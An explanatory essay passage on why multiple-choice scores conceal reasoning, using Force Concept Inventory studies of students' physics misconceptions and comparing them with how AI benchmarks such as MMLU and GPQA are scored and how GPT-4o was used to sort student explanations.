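# What multiple-choice scores hide about the reasoning of students and AI models

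## What a multiple-choice answer records and what it leaves out

A multiple-choice item is a test question for which the test-taker picks an answer from a list. The text of the question is called the stem, and the possible answers are called options. One option is correct. The others, called distractors, are wrong, and ideally each attracts people who hold a particular misconception. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) traces the format to a reading test that Frederick Kelly devised in Kansas in 1914. The US Army began using it to test intelligence three years later, and it eventually spread to schools and college admissions thanks to machines that could score the answer sheets.

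An open-ended question has no options, so the test-taker answers in words, numbers or a drawing. Someone then has to read and judge the answer, which takes time, and graders may disagree. A letter on an answer sheet avoids both problems, but two people can choose the same letter for quite different reasons. Those reasons matter to a teacher deciding what to explain next, and to the developers of AI language models (the programs behind chatbots), who compare their models partly by scores on multiple-choice tests.

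The chosen letter leaves out the reasoning that produced the answer. Nobody observes that reasoning directly. A written explanation gives some evidence of it but may differ from it.

### One item about a ball

Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer (1992), in *Force Concept Inventory*, published a test of basic ideas about force and motion. One of its items concerns a boy who throws a steel ball straight up. Leaving air resistance aside, the student has to choose which forces act on the ball until it comes back to the ground. In paraphrase, the options are:

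- **A.** The ball's weight, together with an upward force that keeps shrinking.
- **B.** On the way up, a shrinking upward force. From the highest point on, a pull of gravity that grows as the ball nears the earth.
- **C.** Constant gravity throughout, plus an upward force that shrinks until the ball reaches the top.
- **D.** Constant gravity and nothing else.
- **E.** None of these, since falling back is simply what a ball does.

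The correct option is D. Once the ball leaves the hand, the hand no longer pushes it. The ball keeps rising because it was already moving, while gravity slows it, stops it and brings it down.

Hestenes and colleagues link option B to three separate misconceptions. The first is that a thrown object carries a store of push that drains away in flight, an idea they label "impetus" after a theory that physicists gave up long ago. The second is that gravity starts to act only when this store has worn down, and the third is that gravity gets stronger as an object falls. B combines all three, but a student need not hold all three to choose it. Someone who believes only that gravity strengthens near the ground will find that idea in no other option, and someone who thinks gravity sets in at the top will also choose B, so the answer sheet shows the same letter for both.

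### Where the Force Concept Inventory came from

The Force Concept Inventory (FCI) is a concept inventory, a standard multiple-choice test of the basic ideas in a subject, with wrong options, called distractors, based on common student errors. Persson (2018), in *Evaluating the Force Concept Inventory for different student groups*, adds that these errors are the usual source of distractors in concept inventories, but not the only one. The wrong options in most classroom tests are not based on comparable research.

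The work began with an earlier mechanics test, which Halloun and Hestenes (1985) describe in *The initial knowledge state of college physics students*. Over three years, they gave successive versions to more than 1,000 students in introductory college courses. The early versions required written answers, and the researchers used those that reflected the most common misconceptions as options in the final version. They also interviewed 22 students who had taken the test to check that the students understood the questions and options.

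About half of the FCI's questions came from that test more or less unchanged. Hestenes, a theoretical physicist at Arizona State University, and his co-authors Wells and Swackhamer, both high-school physics teachers, organised the new test around a table that sorts the Newtonian ideas making up the concept of force into six groups. A second table lists 28 misconceptions and the answer options that suggest a student holds each one. Swackhamer interviewed 20 high-school students about their choices. Hestenes interviewed 16 beginning graduate students, most for more than half an hour, about the questions they had missed. The original test had 29 questions. It had been revised by 1995, and the version now in use has 30, each with five options.

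The second table depends in two places on what students told the interviewers. One item asks why a rubber ball reverses direction when it bounces off the floor, and two of its distractors appeal to the conservation of energy and of momentum. The table links both to the belief that only active agents, usually living things, can exert a force. Hestenes and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of the distractors doesn't suggest this belief, but they made the link because students who defended those choices in interviews appealed to it. Another misconception is that centrifugal force is a separate force acting on things that move in a circle. They wrote that a student's choice of option only suggests this misconception, and that confirming it would take an interview or an explanation from the student.

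The designers of the Force Concept Inventory (FCI) advised that "one should not give great weight to individual items", because a student without Newtonian ideas will sometimes choose the correct option and a student with them will sometimes miss it. They trusted the pattern of answers over the whole test. Hestenes and Halloun (1995) repeated the point in *Interpreting the Force Concept Inventory* after other researchers had questioned what the test measures. The FCI covers each group of ideas with several questions in different settings, so that a lucky correct answer on one can be offset by a miss on another. The designers took its distractors from interviews so that students would find them very reasonable.

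Hestenes and Halloun also argued that a wrong answer to one question is highly informative, and much more so than a right one, because the correct option looks so obvious to anyone who knows mechanics. Their argument is persuasive in that a wrong answer is good evidence that something is missing from the student's understanding. But it may not show what is missing, because a student can reach the same distractor by more than one route, as option B in the item about the ball shows. The distractors may also not cover the ideas that students actually have. Rebello and Zollman (2004) examined this in *The effect of distracters on student performance on the force concept inventory* by giving students some of the questions without options.

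### Four combinations, two marks

An answer can be right or wrong, and the reasoning behind it can be sound or unsound. That makes four combinations:

| | Sound reasoning | Unsound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | Understanding, correctly credited | False positive |
| **Wrong answer** | False negative | Lack of understanding, correctly marked |

A false positive is a correct answer from someone who lacks the understanding the item is meant to test. The simplest cause is luck, since a blind guess among five options is right one time in five. Memorisation can also produce false positives. A student who has memorised "only gravity" as the answer about the ball will choose D but may still believe that the ball carries a stored push. Hestenes and colleagues warned teachers about coaching for this reason, noting that students can memorise the FCI's answers and that the answers mean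 little without the reasoning behind them.

False negatives have more mundane causes. Some Harvard students took the FCI on computers that did not let them return to earlier questions, and they reported noticing mistakes they could no longer correct. One graduate student Hestenes interviewed understood all the physics on the test but missed several questions because of weak English.

A multiple-choice score counts right answers whether or not the reasoning behind them was sound, and it treats all wrong answers alike too. Out of 100 students answering an item, let *a* be the number who are right with sound reasoning, *b* right with unsound reasoning, and *c* wrong with sound reasoning. The score is *a* + *b*, but the number of students who understand is *a* + *c*. The score overstates understanding by *b* − *c*, and the results show neither number. A score of 60 could come from a class in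 which 60 students understand the idea, or from one in which 35 do and another 25 reached the correct option some other way. If *b* and *c* are equal, the score matches the number of students who understand, but the test still misjudges every student in both groups.

Hestenes and colleagues recommended treating an FCI score as an upper bound on a student's understanding, except perhaps when it is above about 80%. In these terms, they assumed that *b* is usually larger than *c*. This is a reasonable working rule for a teacher, but it does not show how far a student's understanding falls below the score. The labels "sound" and "unsound" are also coarse, since a student can reason well for three steps and badly for the fourth.

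### Two classes with the same results

Wrong answers pose a further problem. Suppose two classes of 100 students answer the item about the ball. In both classes, 30 students choose option B and the other 70 split the same way among the remaining options. For simplicity, assume that each student who chose B did so because of a single error.

| Error that led to option B | First class | Second class |
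|---|---|---|
| The push from the hand stays in the ball and drains away | 15 | 5 |
| Gravity begins to act only when that push has gone | 10 | 5 |
| Gravity gets much stronger as the ball nears the ground | 5 | 20 |
| **Students choosing B** | **30** | **30** |

A teacher who looks only at the answers sees the same results for both classes, but the classes need different lessons. In the first class, 25 of the 30 students who chose B believe in a leftover push, and they need to learn that a moving object needs no force to keep it moving. In the second class, 20 of the 30 are wrong about the strength of gravity. They need a short calculation showing that the pull of gravity changes by about one part in a million over the few metres of a throw. A lesson on leftover push would not correct their mistake.

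Hestenes and Halloun describe student beliefs about physics as loosely related and sometimes inconsistent, so a student may hold two of these mistaken beliefs at once, or switch between them from one day to the next. This makes an answer of B harder to interpret than the table suggests.

### How much one answer can carry

Distractor analysis draws conclusions from which wrong options people choose and how often. Better distractors make it more useful, but any single answer can still provide only a limited amount of information. Information theory measures this amount in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An observation with *k* possible outcomes carries at most log₂ *k* bits. A right-or-wrong mark therefore carries at most one bit, a choice among four options at most two, and a choice among five, as on the FCI,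 at most about 2.3.

These maximums apply only when all outcomes are equally likely, which is rarely true on a real test. If a test-taker gets 90% of items right, a right-or-wrong mark carries an average of 0.47 bits of information.

The number of ways to reason about a question has no such limit. If eight lines of reasoning are equally common, identifying the one a student used takes three bits, but an answer to a four-option item can provide at most two. Among the 30 students in the first class who chose B, the uncertainty about which error was responsible is still 1.46 bits. In the second class it is 1.25 bits. Counting the letters more carefully will not reduce either figure, because all these students gave the same letter.

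More items can reduce this ambiguity. Another question on the original FCI is about a stone falling from a roof, and one of its wrong options is that the stone speeds up mainly because gravity grows stronger closer to the earth. A student who picks that option and also picks B for the thrown ball probably has the third error in the table. Answers to 30 questions with five options each can together carry up to about 70 bits, which supports the advice to read the test as a whole. The total score carries less than five bits because it has only 31 possible values, from 0 to 30, so most of the information the answers might have held is lost.

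### The same kind of score for language models

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that developers and independent testers use to compare AI models, usually by the share answered correctly. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced one of the best known, MMLU. It has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine. Students collected them from freely available sources, such as practice questions for professional examinations. In the original procedure, the model receives the question and the options, followed by the word "Answer", and assigns a probability to each of the letters A, B, C and D without writing any working. The letter with the highest probability counts as its answer, and the score is the share of correct answers, with 25% expected from guessing. A model that puts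 30% on the right letter and slightly less on each of the others gets the same credit as one that puts 99% on the right letter.

Testers can also let a model write freely and then extract the letter from its text. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* specifies this for a multilingual benchmark related to MMLU, using an automatic pattern search to find the letter. Some datasets leave out even the letter. The MMLU data used in *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) cover 4,272 models but show only whether each model answered each question correctly, which makes distractor analysis impossible.

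GPQA is harder and narrower. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes it as 448 four-option questions that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote to be "Google-proof", meaning that skilled people from other fields should struggle with them even with free use of the web. Random guessing would again score about 25%. Testers often use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions for which two independent experts both chose the correct option and most of the non-experts did not. Like the scoring, this selection was based on final answers.

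*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 questions from specialists in more than a hundred subjects. Only 24% are multiple-choice, with five or more options each. The rest require a short exact answer, such as a number or a name. The model writes out its reasoning step by step, in a chain of thought, before giving its answer. A second language model then checks whether the final answer matches the official one. The chain of thought earns no marks, so the score leaves out the reasoning even on questions without options. When a model got a draft question right by faulty reasoning, Phan and colleagues encouraged the question's writer to change it, for instance by altering the number of options, to discourage "false positives". The term had much the same meaning in earlier work on the FCI.

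Scores show which of two models gets more of these questions right, but they are less reliable evidence of how a model reasons or how it will do on questions unlike those in the test. Physics education researchers found that the FCI's distractors often fail to match the wrong ideas students express in their own words, and that students can choose correct answers through wrong reasoning. This was true even though the FCI's developers had spent years collecting errors from the same kind of people who would later take the test. MMLU's questions came from material written for human examinees, so its distractors reflect, at best, the mistakes of people. Humanity's Last Exam did screen its questions on language models, but a question passed that stage because the models failed it, whatever the cause. A language model's score would be the same whether it made the mistakes that people make or others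 that no question writer thought of.

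## Physics questions asked with and without answer options

Rebello and Zollman compared students' answers to four FCI questions with and without options, to see whether the options change how many students answer correctly and which mistakes they make. The students were taking an introductory algebra-based physics course at Kansas State University. Most planned to become doctors or vets, and they had typically taken a year of high school physics.

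The researchers chose questions that, according to published data, touched on the largest number of misconceptions:

- **The string question.** A steel ball swings in a horizontal circle on a string, and the string breaks. Which path does the ball follow, seen from above?
- **The airliner question.** A bowling ball falls out of the cargo bay of an airliner in level flight. Which path does a person on the ground see?
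- **The box question.** A woman pushes a large box across the floor at constant speed and then stops pushing. How does the box move?
- **The truck question.** A small car pushes a broken-down truck, and both are speeding up. How does the car's push on the truck compare with the truck's push on the car?

In the open-ended versions, students had to draw the path on a diagram for the string and airliner questions and describe the motion for the box question. The truck question needed more rewriting, and Rebello and Zollman split it into three sub-questions.

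On the first day of the course, 238 students each received one of two questionnaires at random. One gave answer options only for the string and airliner questions, and the other only for the box and truck questions. Every student therefore answered two questions in each format, and each half of the class served as a comparison group for the other. The results did not count towards grades. The researchers developed categories for the open answers after reading them. Three of the researchers then independently sorted every answer, agreeing more than 90% of the time.

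### Wrong answers with no matching option

On the string question, the correct path is a straight line at a tangent to the circle. Rebello and Zollman found that 62% of students chose it when given options and 58% drew it when given none. The wrong answers differed more between the two formats. With options, 22% of students chose one of two distractors that nobody drew. One of these was a path that keeps curving after the string breaks. Without options, 22% of students drew the most common wrong path, whereas no more than 15% chose any single distractor. About 9% of students drew paths that are not among the FCI's options.

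The mismatch was larger on the airliner question. The bowling ball keeps the aircraft's forward speed as it falls, so its path curves forwards and down. When given options, 22% of students chose that path, and the share who drew it was within 7 percentage points of that figure. But the most common wrong drawing, made by 28% of students, matched none of the options. A teacher with only the multiple-choice results would have learned that 37% of students chose one particular wrong option and that nobody chose the fifth, but would have missed this error.

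Students' answers to the box question show that open responses can be ambiguous. Given options, 39% of students chose the correct answer, that the box starts slowing at once and comes to a stop, and 51% chose the distractor in which it stops immediately. Without options, 32% wrote that the box slows to a stop, 10% wrote that it stops suddenly, and 43% wrote only that it "stops". Rebello and Zollman put these short answers in a separate category because they were less sure what those students meant.

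Parker, Hedgeland and colleagues (2023) ran into the same problem with the same question in *Establishing a physics concept inventory using computer marked free-response questions*. They turned much of the FCI into short written questions and wrote pattern-matching rules for a computer to mark the answers. "The box slows down and stops" counted as correct and "the box stops" as wrong. After three rounds of development and 432 answers, the rules still could not reliably separate the two, so the researchers restored the question's options. The options forced students to choose between a gradual and an immediate stop, a distinction many left out when they wrote freely. If a quarter of the 43% who wrote "stops" in Rebello and Zollman's study had pictured the box slowing down first, the share of correct open answers would rise from 32% to about 43%. But "stops" and "stops suddenly" together make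 up 53%, close to the 51% who chose the immediate stop from the list, which suggests that most of these students did mean an immediate stop.

### The truck and the car

By Newton's third law, the car and the truck push on each other with equal force, even while both are speeding up. With options, 22% of students chose equal forces and 60% chose a greater push from the car. Without options, 42% answered that the forces were equal, 49% that one vehicle pushed harder, and 9% that the other did. The paper's text and table contradict each other on which vehicle the 49% chose. The table's version, in which they chose the car, is more likely, because Sands, Parker and colleagues (2018) report in *Using concept inventories to measure understanding* that the great majority of British students who have not yet studied university physics choose the car when they have options.

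Sands and colleagues also looked into why students choose the car. Most could state the third law correctly, even months after leaving school, but they applied the second law, reasoning that anything speeding up must have a net force on it. Most answered correctly after building a mathematical model of the situation. A teacher who saw only that many students chose the car might conclude that the class had never learned the third law and teach it again, when the students needed help applying it.

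The third sub-question asked whether the earlier answers would change if the truck's engine were running. 39% of students said they would, including more than 35% of those who had answered the first two sub-questions correctly. Only 9% of students chose the FCI distractor that mentions the truck's engine from the list. Rebello and Zollman concluded that a direct question exposes a difficulty that stays hidden when the same idea is one option among five. A direct question can also suggest to students that the engine ought to matter, so the 39% may overstate how many would have brought it up themselves.

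### How far the scores agree

Rebello and Zollman concluded that the share of correct answers was about the same in both formats. This holds for three of the four questions:

| Question | Correct with options | Correct without options |
|---|---|---|
| String | 62% | 58% |
| Airliner | 22% | within 7 points |
| Box | 39% | 32% |
| Truck | 22% | 42% |

About 119 students answered each version of a question. With groups of that size, chance alone can produce a difference of up to about 12 points between two equally difficult versions. The first three results are therefore consistent with equal difficulty, but also with a real difference of several points. The 20-point gap on the truck question is too large to attribute to chance.

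The rewording may explain some of that gap. In the open version, students first had to say whether the car exerts a force on the truck and whether the truck exerts one on the car, and 98% said yes to each. Answering these questions may have reminded them that forces come in pairs just before they compared the two forces.

The 22% is also doubtful. Rebello and Zollman later gave the unchanged FCI questions to a second group of students. On the truck question, the published percentages for all five options are identical in the two groups, while the share of correct answers on the other three questions differed by 8 to 25 points. One set of truck percentages may be an accidental copy of the other. In the text of an earlier version of their paper, Rebello and Zollman reported that 61% answered correctly with options, which is impossible if 60% chose a distractor. The truck question is therefore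 poor evidence either for or against equal scores.

Each student saw each question in only one format, so even an exact match between the formats would describe only the class as a whole. It would not show whether the students who chose the right path would also have drawn it. Other research has found mixed results. Wilcox and Pollock (2014), in *Coupled Multiple-response vs. Free-response Conceptual Assessment*, review several comparisons. In one, by Lin and Singh, two FCI questions produced similar average scores with and without options. In another, FCI answers correlated moderately with written exam answers on the same physics, but individual students often responded quite differently in the two settings.

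Small changes in a question can also change students' answers, even when the options stay the same. Rebello and Zollman describe an experiment by Schecker and Gerdes, who asked 87 students about the forces on a golf ball in flight. Forty-two of them included a force in the direction of motion, which is wrong. When the researchers changed the golf ball to a football, 23 of those 42 chose only gravity, or gravity and air resistance. A student's wrong answer about one ball may therefore be a poor predictor of the same student's answer about another.

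### Students' own wrong answers as distractors

In the second phase, Rebello and Zollman made distractors out of the wrong answers they had collected. They gave 234 students in the same kind of course one of three multiple-choice questionnaires at random, again on the first day. The first had the original FCI options. In the second, common wrong answers from the open-ended questions replaced distractors that few students had chosen. The third combined both sets. The share of correct answers was:

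| Question | Original options | Students' answers swapped in | Both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| String | 54% | 74% | 58% |
| Airliner | 43% | 32% | 27% |
| Box | 64% | 13% | 21% |
| Truck | 22% | 23% | 21% |

About 78 students answered each version, so differences under about 15 points could be due to chance. The string and box questions show clear effects in opposite directions.

The string question became easier when students' own answers replaced two of the original distractors. The new distractors attracted fewer than 5% of students, while the two they replaced had attracted 19%, and the share of correct answers rose by 20 percentage points. One of the replaced distractors was the curved path that no student had drawn in the first phase. When the combined version included it again, 21% chose it. The curved path may have exposed these students' weak grasp of the physics, or it may have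 suggested an idea they would not have had otherwise. Both accounts fit the percentages, and only interviews or written explanations could show which is correct.

On the airliner question, the new distractor was a straight diagonal line running backwards. In the swapped version, 22% of students chose it and only 5% chose the backward curve, an original distractor that 23% had chosen on the original questionnaire. Rebello and Zollman inferred that students who preferred the diagonal had chosen the curve when it was the closest option available. The combined share for the two backward paths varied little across the three versions (23%, 27% and 29%), which supports this inference. The original distractor did detect a real belief, that the ball falls behind the aircraft, but many of the students who held that belief pictured a straight path rather than a curve.

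The box question shows how much scores can depend on a single option. The new distractor was that the box keeps its speed if the floor has no friction and slows to a stop if there is friction. In the swapped version, 60% of students chose it, and the share of correct answers fell from 64% to 13%. In the combined version, 49% chose it and 21% answered correctly. Fewer than 10% of students had given this answer in the first phase, when they wrote freely.

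It is debatable whether the option is wrong, because both halves of the statement are true. The woman had to push to keep the box at constant speed, so there must be friction, and a student who misses this has overlooked something in the question. But Rebello and Zollman acknowledged that students used to frictionless textbook problems may choose the option as the safe answer. If it counts as correct, the three shares become 64%, 73% and 70%, and the collapse disappears.

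Scores on the truck question barely changed. In the new versions, Rebello and Zollman asked separately about a running engine, and 30% to 35% of students said their answer would depend on the truck's gear. In the first phase, when students had to give their own reasons, no more than about 14% had mentioned the gear. Here too, many more students accepted an idea when it was presented to them than had thought of it themselves.

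Rebello and Zollman concluded that the Force Concept Inventory (FCI) works as well as open-ended questions for counting correct answers, but that its wrong options may be a poor guide to what students fail to understand. Their evidence about the wrong options is good, though limited to four questions at one university. Their second phase showed that the number of students who answer correctly depends on which wrong options they see, so the conclusion about correct answers needs qualifying. In the first phase, students answered the open versions of the string and airliner questions by drawing a ball's path. A drawing shows where a student thinks the ball will go but not why, so it reveals little more about reasoning than a chosen option does.

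Students are aware that options help them. In *Student Reaction to a Modified Force Concept Inventory*, Parker, Hedgeland and colleagues (2022) gave students a test that mixed multiple-choice and written-answer questions, then asked 229 of them which type they preferred. Of these, 150 preferred multiple choice and 44 preferred to write their own answers. Thirty-eight students valued the guidance the options gave, while three who preferred writing said that options made them doubt answers they had already worked out.

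### How test designers use open answers

Designers of later physics tests also built distractors from what students wrote. In *Multiple-choice test of energy and momentum concepts*, Singh and Rosengrant (2016) describe how they made a 25-question test now known as the Energy and Momentum Conceptual Survey. They first gave students about 50 open-ended questions that asked for reasons as well as answers, and had ten students think aloud in interviews. They used the most frequent responses to choose the distractors. They kept interviewing students and adjusting questions over several years, during which more than 3,000 students took the test.

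The interviews still showed that students made the same choice for different reasons. One question asks when a cyclist's mechanical energy, the sum of kinetic and potential energy, stays constant. A popular wrong answer includes the case where the cyclist rides uphill at constant speed. Singh and Rosengrant thought some students chose it because they confused kinetic energy with mechanical energy. One interviewed student knew the difference but chose it because he believed potential energy could not change if kinetic energy did not. When the interviewer pressed him, he noticed that the cyclist's height was increasing and became confused.

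Wilcox and Pollock found ordinary distractors inadequate for a more advanced subject, electrostatics, which is the physics of stationary electric charges. They had many written answers to an electrostatics test and tried to make a multiple-choice version. One correct answer and three to five wrong ones could not cover the range of partly correct justifications that students had given, so they had students choose a method and then tick every reason that supported it. On a typical question, the method earned up to three points and the reasons up to two, and students lost points for inconsistent reasons. Average scores matched those on the written test, and random guessing earned about 13%.

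Nearly three-quarters of the written answers contained at least one element that matched an option in the new version. That is encouraging for tests with options, but an answer with one matching element could still contain a mistake that no option covers, and more than a quarter of the answers had no matching element.

More recent test designers have tried to establish what reasoning lies behind each answer option before using it. Vignal, Geschwind and colleagues (2023), in *Survey of physics reasoning on uncertainty concepts in experiments*, did this for a test on measurement uncertainty, using 39 interviews and trials with around 2,000 students. In one question, a string holds 520 grams but breaks at 540, and students estimate the mass at which it breaks. Those who answered 520 usually reasoned that this was the last mass the string was known to hold, and those who answered 530 took the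 midpoint. Most revisions to the test dealt with cases where students gave the same answer for different reasons, or different answers for the same reason. Vignal and colleagues still expected to miss some of the students' reasoning, and they meant the results to describe classes rather than individual students.

### A language model sorts more than a thousand explanations

Interviews and hand-sorting take too long for a course with a thousand students. In *Using an LLM to Investigate Students’ Explanations on Conceptual Physics Questions*, Savage and Rebello (2025) instead used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to sort students' written explanations. They removed the answer options from three questions on the Energy and Momentum Conceptual Survey and asked students to write a claim, the evidence for it and their reasoning. The students had practised this form of argument throughout the course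 and took the test in week 12, after the relevant teaching. The paper gives the number of students as 1,131 in some places and 1,153 in others.

In the blocks question, one bullet sticks in a wooden block and another bounces back from a steel block. The steel block moves off faster, because reversing the bullet takes a larger change in momentum than stopping it. In the spheres question, two spheres collide and stick together, and students have to name the principles needed to find the final height. They need conservation of momentum for the collision and conservation of energy for the rise that follows. In the balls question, students compare the forces that a bouncing rubber ball and a ball of putty exert on a surface, and the rubber ball exerts the larger force.

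Savage and Rebello told GPT-4o to act as an experienced physics educator, to work through each answer step by step, and to mark the claim and the explanation separately. An answer counted as correct overall only if both were right. GPT-4o also had to assign each answer to a category, aiming for up to six per question, with one reserved for correct understanding. It received no list of known misconceptions. The results, as shares of all students, were:

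| | Blocks | Spheres | Balls |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fully correct** | 33% | 27% | 45% |
| **Largest wrong category** | Misapplying collision type, 34% | Omitting energy conservation, 37% | Misapplying momentum principle, 17% |
| **Second** | Misapplying momentum principle, 26% | Misapplying energy principle, 20% | Misapplying collision concepts, 13% |
| **Third** | Misapplying work-energy principle, 2% | Omitting momentum conservation, 12% | Misapplying force concepts, 10% |
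| **Fourth** | Misidentifying collision type, 2% | Misapplying impulse principle, 2% | Misapplying impulse principle, 7% |
| **Fifth** | Misidentifying Newton's second law, 1% | Misapplying momentum principle, 1% | Misapplying energy principle, 6% |

Savage and Rebello concluded that several of these categories matched none of the original distractors. They described the three distractors in the blocks question as misapplications of momentum conservation, energy conservation and Newton's laws. None of these covers errors about the type of collision, GPT-4o's largest category.

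They also quote a student who correctly claimed that the steel block moves faster, but who thought momentum is conserved when the bullet bounces off the steel and not when it hits the wood. Momentum is conserved in both collisions, and only kinetic energy is lost in the wood. If the question had offered options, this student would probably have chosen the correct one and received full credit. Sands and colleagues found a similar case on the truck question, where a student wrote that the forces were equal but that the truck would accelerate more slowly than the car pushing it, although the two stay in contact. These cases show that false positives occur, and other researchers have measured how often they occur on the FCI.

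### How much the marks and categories can support

A human grader marked a random 20% of the answers, or 231, to check GPT-4o's marks. The shares of fully correct answers differed by no more than three percentage points on any question. Agreement on individual answers was less close. Savage and Rebello measured it with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (A₀ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

Here A₀ is the share of answers on which the two graders agree, and Aₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each marks an answer correct. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Kappa was 0.74 for the blocks, 0.65 for the spheres and 0.89 for the balls.

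On the spheres question, GPT-4o marked 27% of answers correct and the human grader 30%. Chance agreement is therefore about 0.27 × 0.30 + 0.73 × 0.70 = 0.59, so a kappa of 0.65 implies that the two disagreed on about 14% of answers. The same calculation gives about 12% for the blocks question and 5% for the balls question. The class averages look nearly identical because most of the disagreements cancelled out. GPT-4o's marks are good enough to estimate how a large class is doing, but less dependable for telling one student what went wrong.

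Parker and colleagues held their computer marking of FCI answers to a stricter standard, a kappa of at least 0.8, which only the balls question would have met. They also compared the computer with the majority view of five human markers, because people mark inconsistently even with a mark scheme. Savage and Rebello had one grader, so some of the disagreements may have been the grader's mistakes rather than GPT-4o's.

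The claim about missing distractors depends on the categories, which nobody checked; the grader checked only whether answers were correct. In one published example, a student answering the spheres question wrote that finding the final height would take both the energy principle and the momentum principle. GPT-4o classified the answer as omitting energy conservation, even though its own comment credited the student with identifying both principles and criticized only the lack of detail. This category was the largest on the question, at 37% of the class, and a single example cannot show how many of those students simply wrote too little.

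The boundaries between the categories are also unclear. GPT-4o put the answer from the student who thought that momentum is lost in the wood under misapplied collision types, but it could equally have gone under misapplied momentum principles, which would match one of the original distractors. On the balls question, GPT-4o criticised a student for a statement about horizontal forces and for not mentioning impulse, but then filed the answer under momentum, even though force and impulse each had their own category. With such broad labels, a category may seem to be missing from the options only because GPT-4o used different words for an error they already cover.

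The instruction to aim for up to six categories will have shaped the results, since each question ended up with exactly five kinds of wrong answer. Savage and Rebello also ran the analysis without a limit and found that the main categories persisted, with some rarer ones added. The broad groups therefore seem fairly stable, but GPT-4o could be consistent and still misread the answers. A language model can also produce much finer categories. In *A bottom-up taxonomy of student discourse with a Socratic AI physics tutor* (2026), a model labelled students' messages to a physics tutoring program, and 357 categories remained after similar labels were merged. A human expert independently labelled 287 of the messages, and the two sets of labels agreed with a kappa of 0.78. Chat messages differ from exam explanations, so this result does not validate Savage and Rebello's categories, but it shows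 that such a check is feasible.

Savage and Rebello's study had no group that answered the same three questions with options. In earlier published results, 25% to 27% of students who had options answered these questions correctly after instruction. Savage and Rebello's students did as well or better, even though they also had to give a sound explanation. The two groups had different teachers and attended different universities, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the format. The study also doesn't show which distractors the students with wrong explanations would have chosen. A stronger version would randomly give half the class the options, as Rebello and Zollman did, and have physicists sort a sample of the explanations without seeing GPT-4o's labels.

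## Right answers from wrong reasoning on the Force Concept Inventory

A student who believes that a push is stored in a moving box and slowly drains away will expect the box to slow down and stop once the woman lets go. That is the correct answer, so the student gets the mark. Hestenes and colleagues noticed this problem in the first FCI results and thought the question could be dropped.

Their general view of false positives was less settled. They called them "occasional" in one passage, but in another they reported that students in Swackhamer's interviews quite often chose correct options for wrong reasons. Three years later, Hestenes and Halloun wrote that the FCI had been "exceptionally successful" at keeping false positives and false negatives down. They put the chance that someone who understands the physics will miss a question at under 10%. They gave no such estimate for false positives,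 only the 20% rate that blind guessing would produce. In the same article, they responded to another team's statistical analysis, which had found that the questions did not group by topic. They argued that false positives had hidden any pattern because most of the students did not yet understand Newton's laws. This explanation is hard to reconcile with false positives being rare.

### Two balls dropped from a roof

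*Making Sense of Students' Answers to Multiple-Choice Questions* (Dufresne, Leonard and Gerace, 2002) examines the first question on the FCI. Two metal balls of the same size, one twice as heavy as the other, fall from the top of a two-storey building, and students compare how long the balls take to land. The times are about the same. Gravity pulls the heavier ball twice as hard, but that ball also has twice the mass to move, so both speed up at the same rate.

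The researchers surveyed 1,046 students at the University of Massachusetts on the first or second day of an introductory physics course. Of these, 527 began with the FCI question and 519 began with a companion question about the forces on the same two balls. All of them finished with a second companion question that combined force and time in each option.

On the FCI question, 69% of students answered correctly. On the question about forces, only 35% did, and 49% said that the forces on the two balls were about equal. The combined question shows how the two results fit together. The 362 students who had answered the FCI question correctly responded to it as follows:

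| Answer to the combined question | Students |
|---|---|
| Twice the force on the heavier ball, same time (correct) | 169 |
| Equal forces, same time | 160 |
| Another answer, or none | 33 |

So 193 of the 362, or 53%, did not get the combined question right. Most of them knew that the balls land together but not why.

The belief in equal forces is odd, because anyone who has carried a heavy bag might expect gravity to pull harder on the heavier ball. Dufresne and colleagues suspected that students had learned by drill that the times are the same and had overgeneralized this to everything about falling objects. Another possibility is that students still thought a larger force would bring a ball down sooner, and worked backwards from equal times to equal forces. They were not simply guessing, since 72% of those who chose equal forces and equal times were confident in their answer, against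 74% of those who answered correctly. Asking students how sure they were would not have separated the two groups.

Dufresne and colleagues concluded that a correct answer to the FCI question was misleading about 50% to 60% of the time. The lower figure is better supported. The higher one is based on the finding that little more than a quarter of all 1,046 students were right about both force and time throughout the survey, but about half of the 1,046 never saw the FCI question. Among those who did, 32% got both it and the combined question right, which means about 53% of correct FCI answers were misleading.

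Whether these were all false positives depends on what the question is meant to test. Hestenes and colleagues list the question under the idea that acceleration due to gravity does not depend on weight, and a student can know that while being wrong about the forces. Dufresne and colleagues also required students to know why, which seems fair for a test of the concept of force. Some of the failures may also have been due to carelessness or changes of mind, since 16% of students gave contradictory pairs of answers. Dufresne and colleagues warned against generalizing from one question to the whole FCI.

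### Questions split into steps

Another way to look for false positives is to break a question into the steps needed to answer it and ask about each step separately. Yasuda, Mae and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing false positives of four questions in the Force Concept Inventory*, gave the FCI with ten such subquestions to 1,145 students at four Japanese universities, at the start of introductory physics courses. They counted a correct answer as a false positive if the student missed any of the subquestions that belonged to it. They chose three questions because earlier interviews had turned up wrong routes to the correct option, and a fourth for comparison:

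- **Question 7** is the string question. Some students chose the correct straight path because they thought a force was pushing the ball along it. The subquestions ask for the direction of the force on the ball and of its velocity just after the string breaks.
- **Question 6** asks for the path of a ball leaving a curved channel. The same wrong idea leads to the correct option.
- **Question 16** has a car pushing a truck at constant speed. The forces between them are equal by Newton's third law, but some students said they were equal because nothing was speeding up. In the earlier interviews, eight out of ten correct answers came about this way.
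- **Question 5** asks which forces act on a ball inside the curved channel. The interviews had found no clearly wrong reasoning behind correct answers to it.

A student can answer question 16 correctly by mistakenly treating the forces on two different objects as if they acted on one. The truck question that Rebello and Zollman used is almost the same, except that both vehicles are speeding up. A student who makes the same mistake there will conclude that the car pushes harder, which is wrong.

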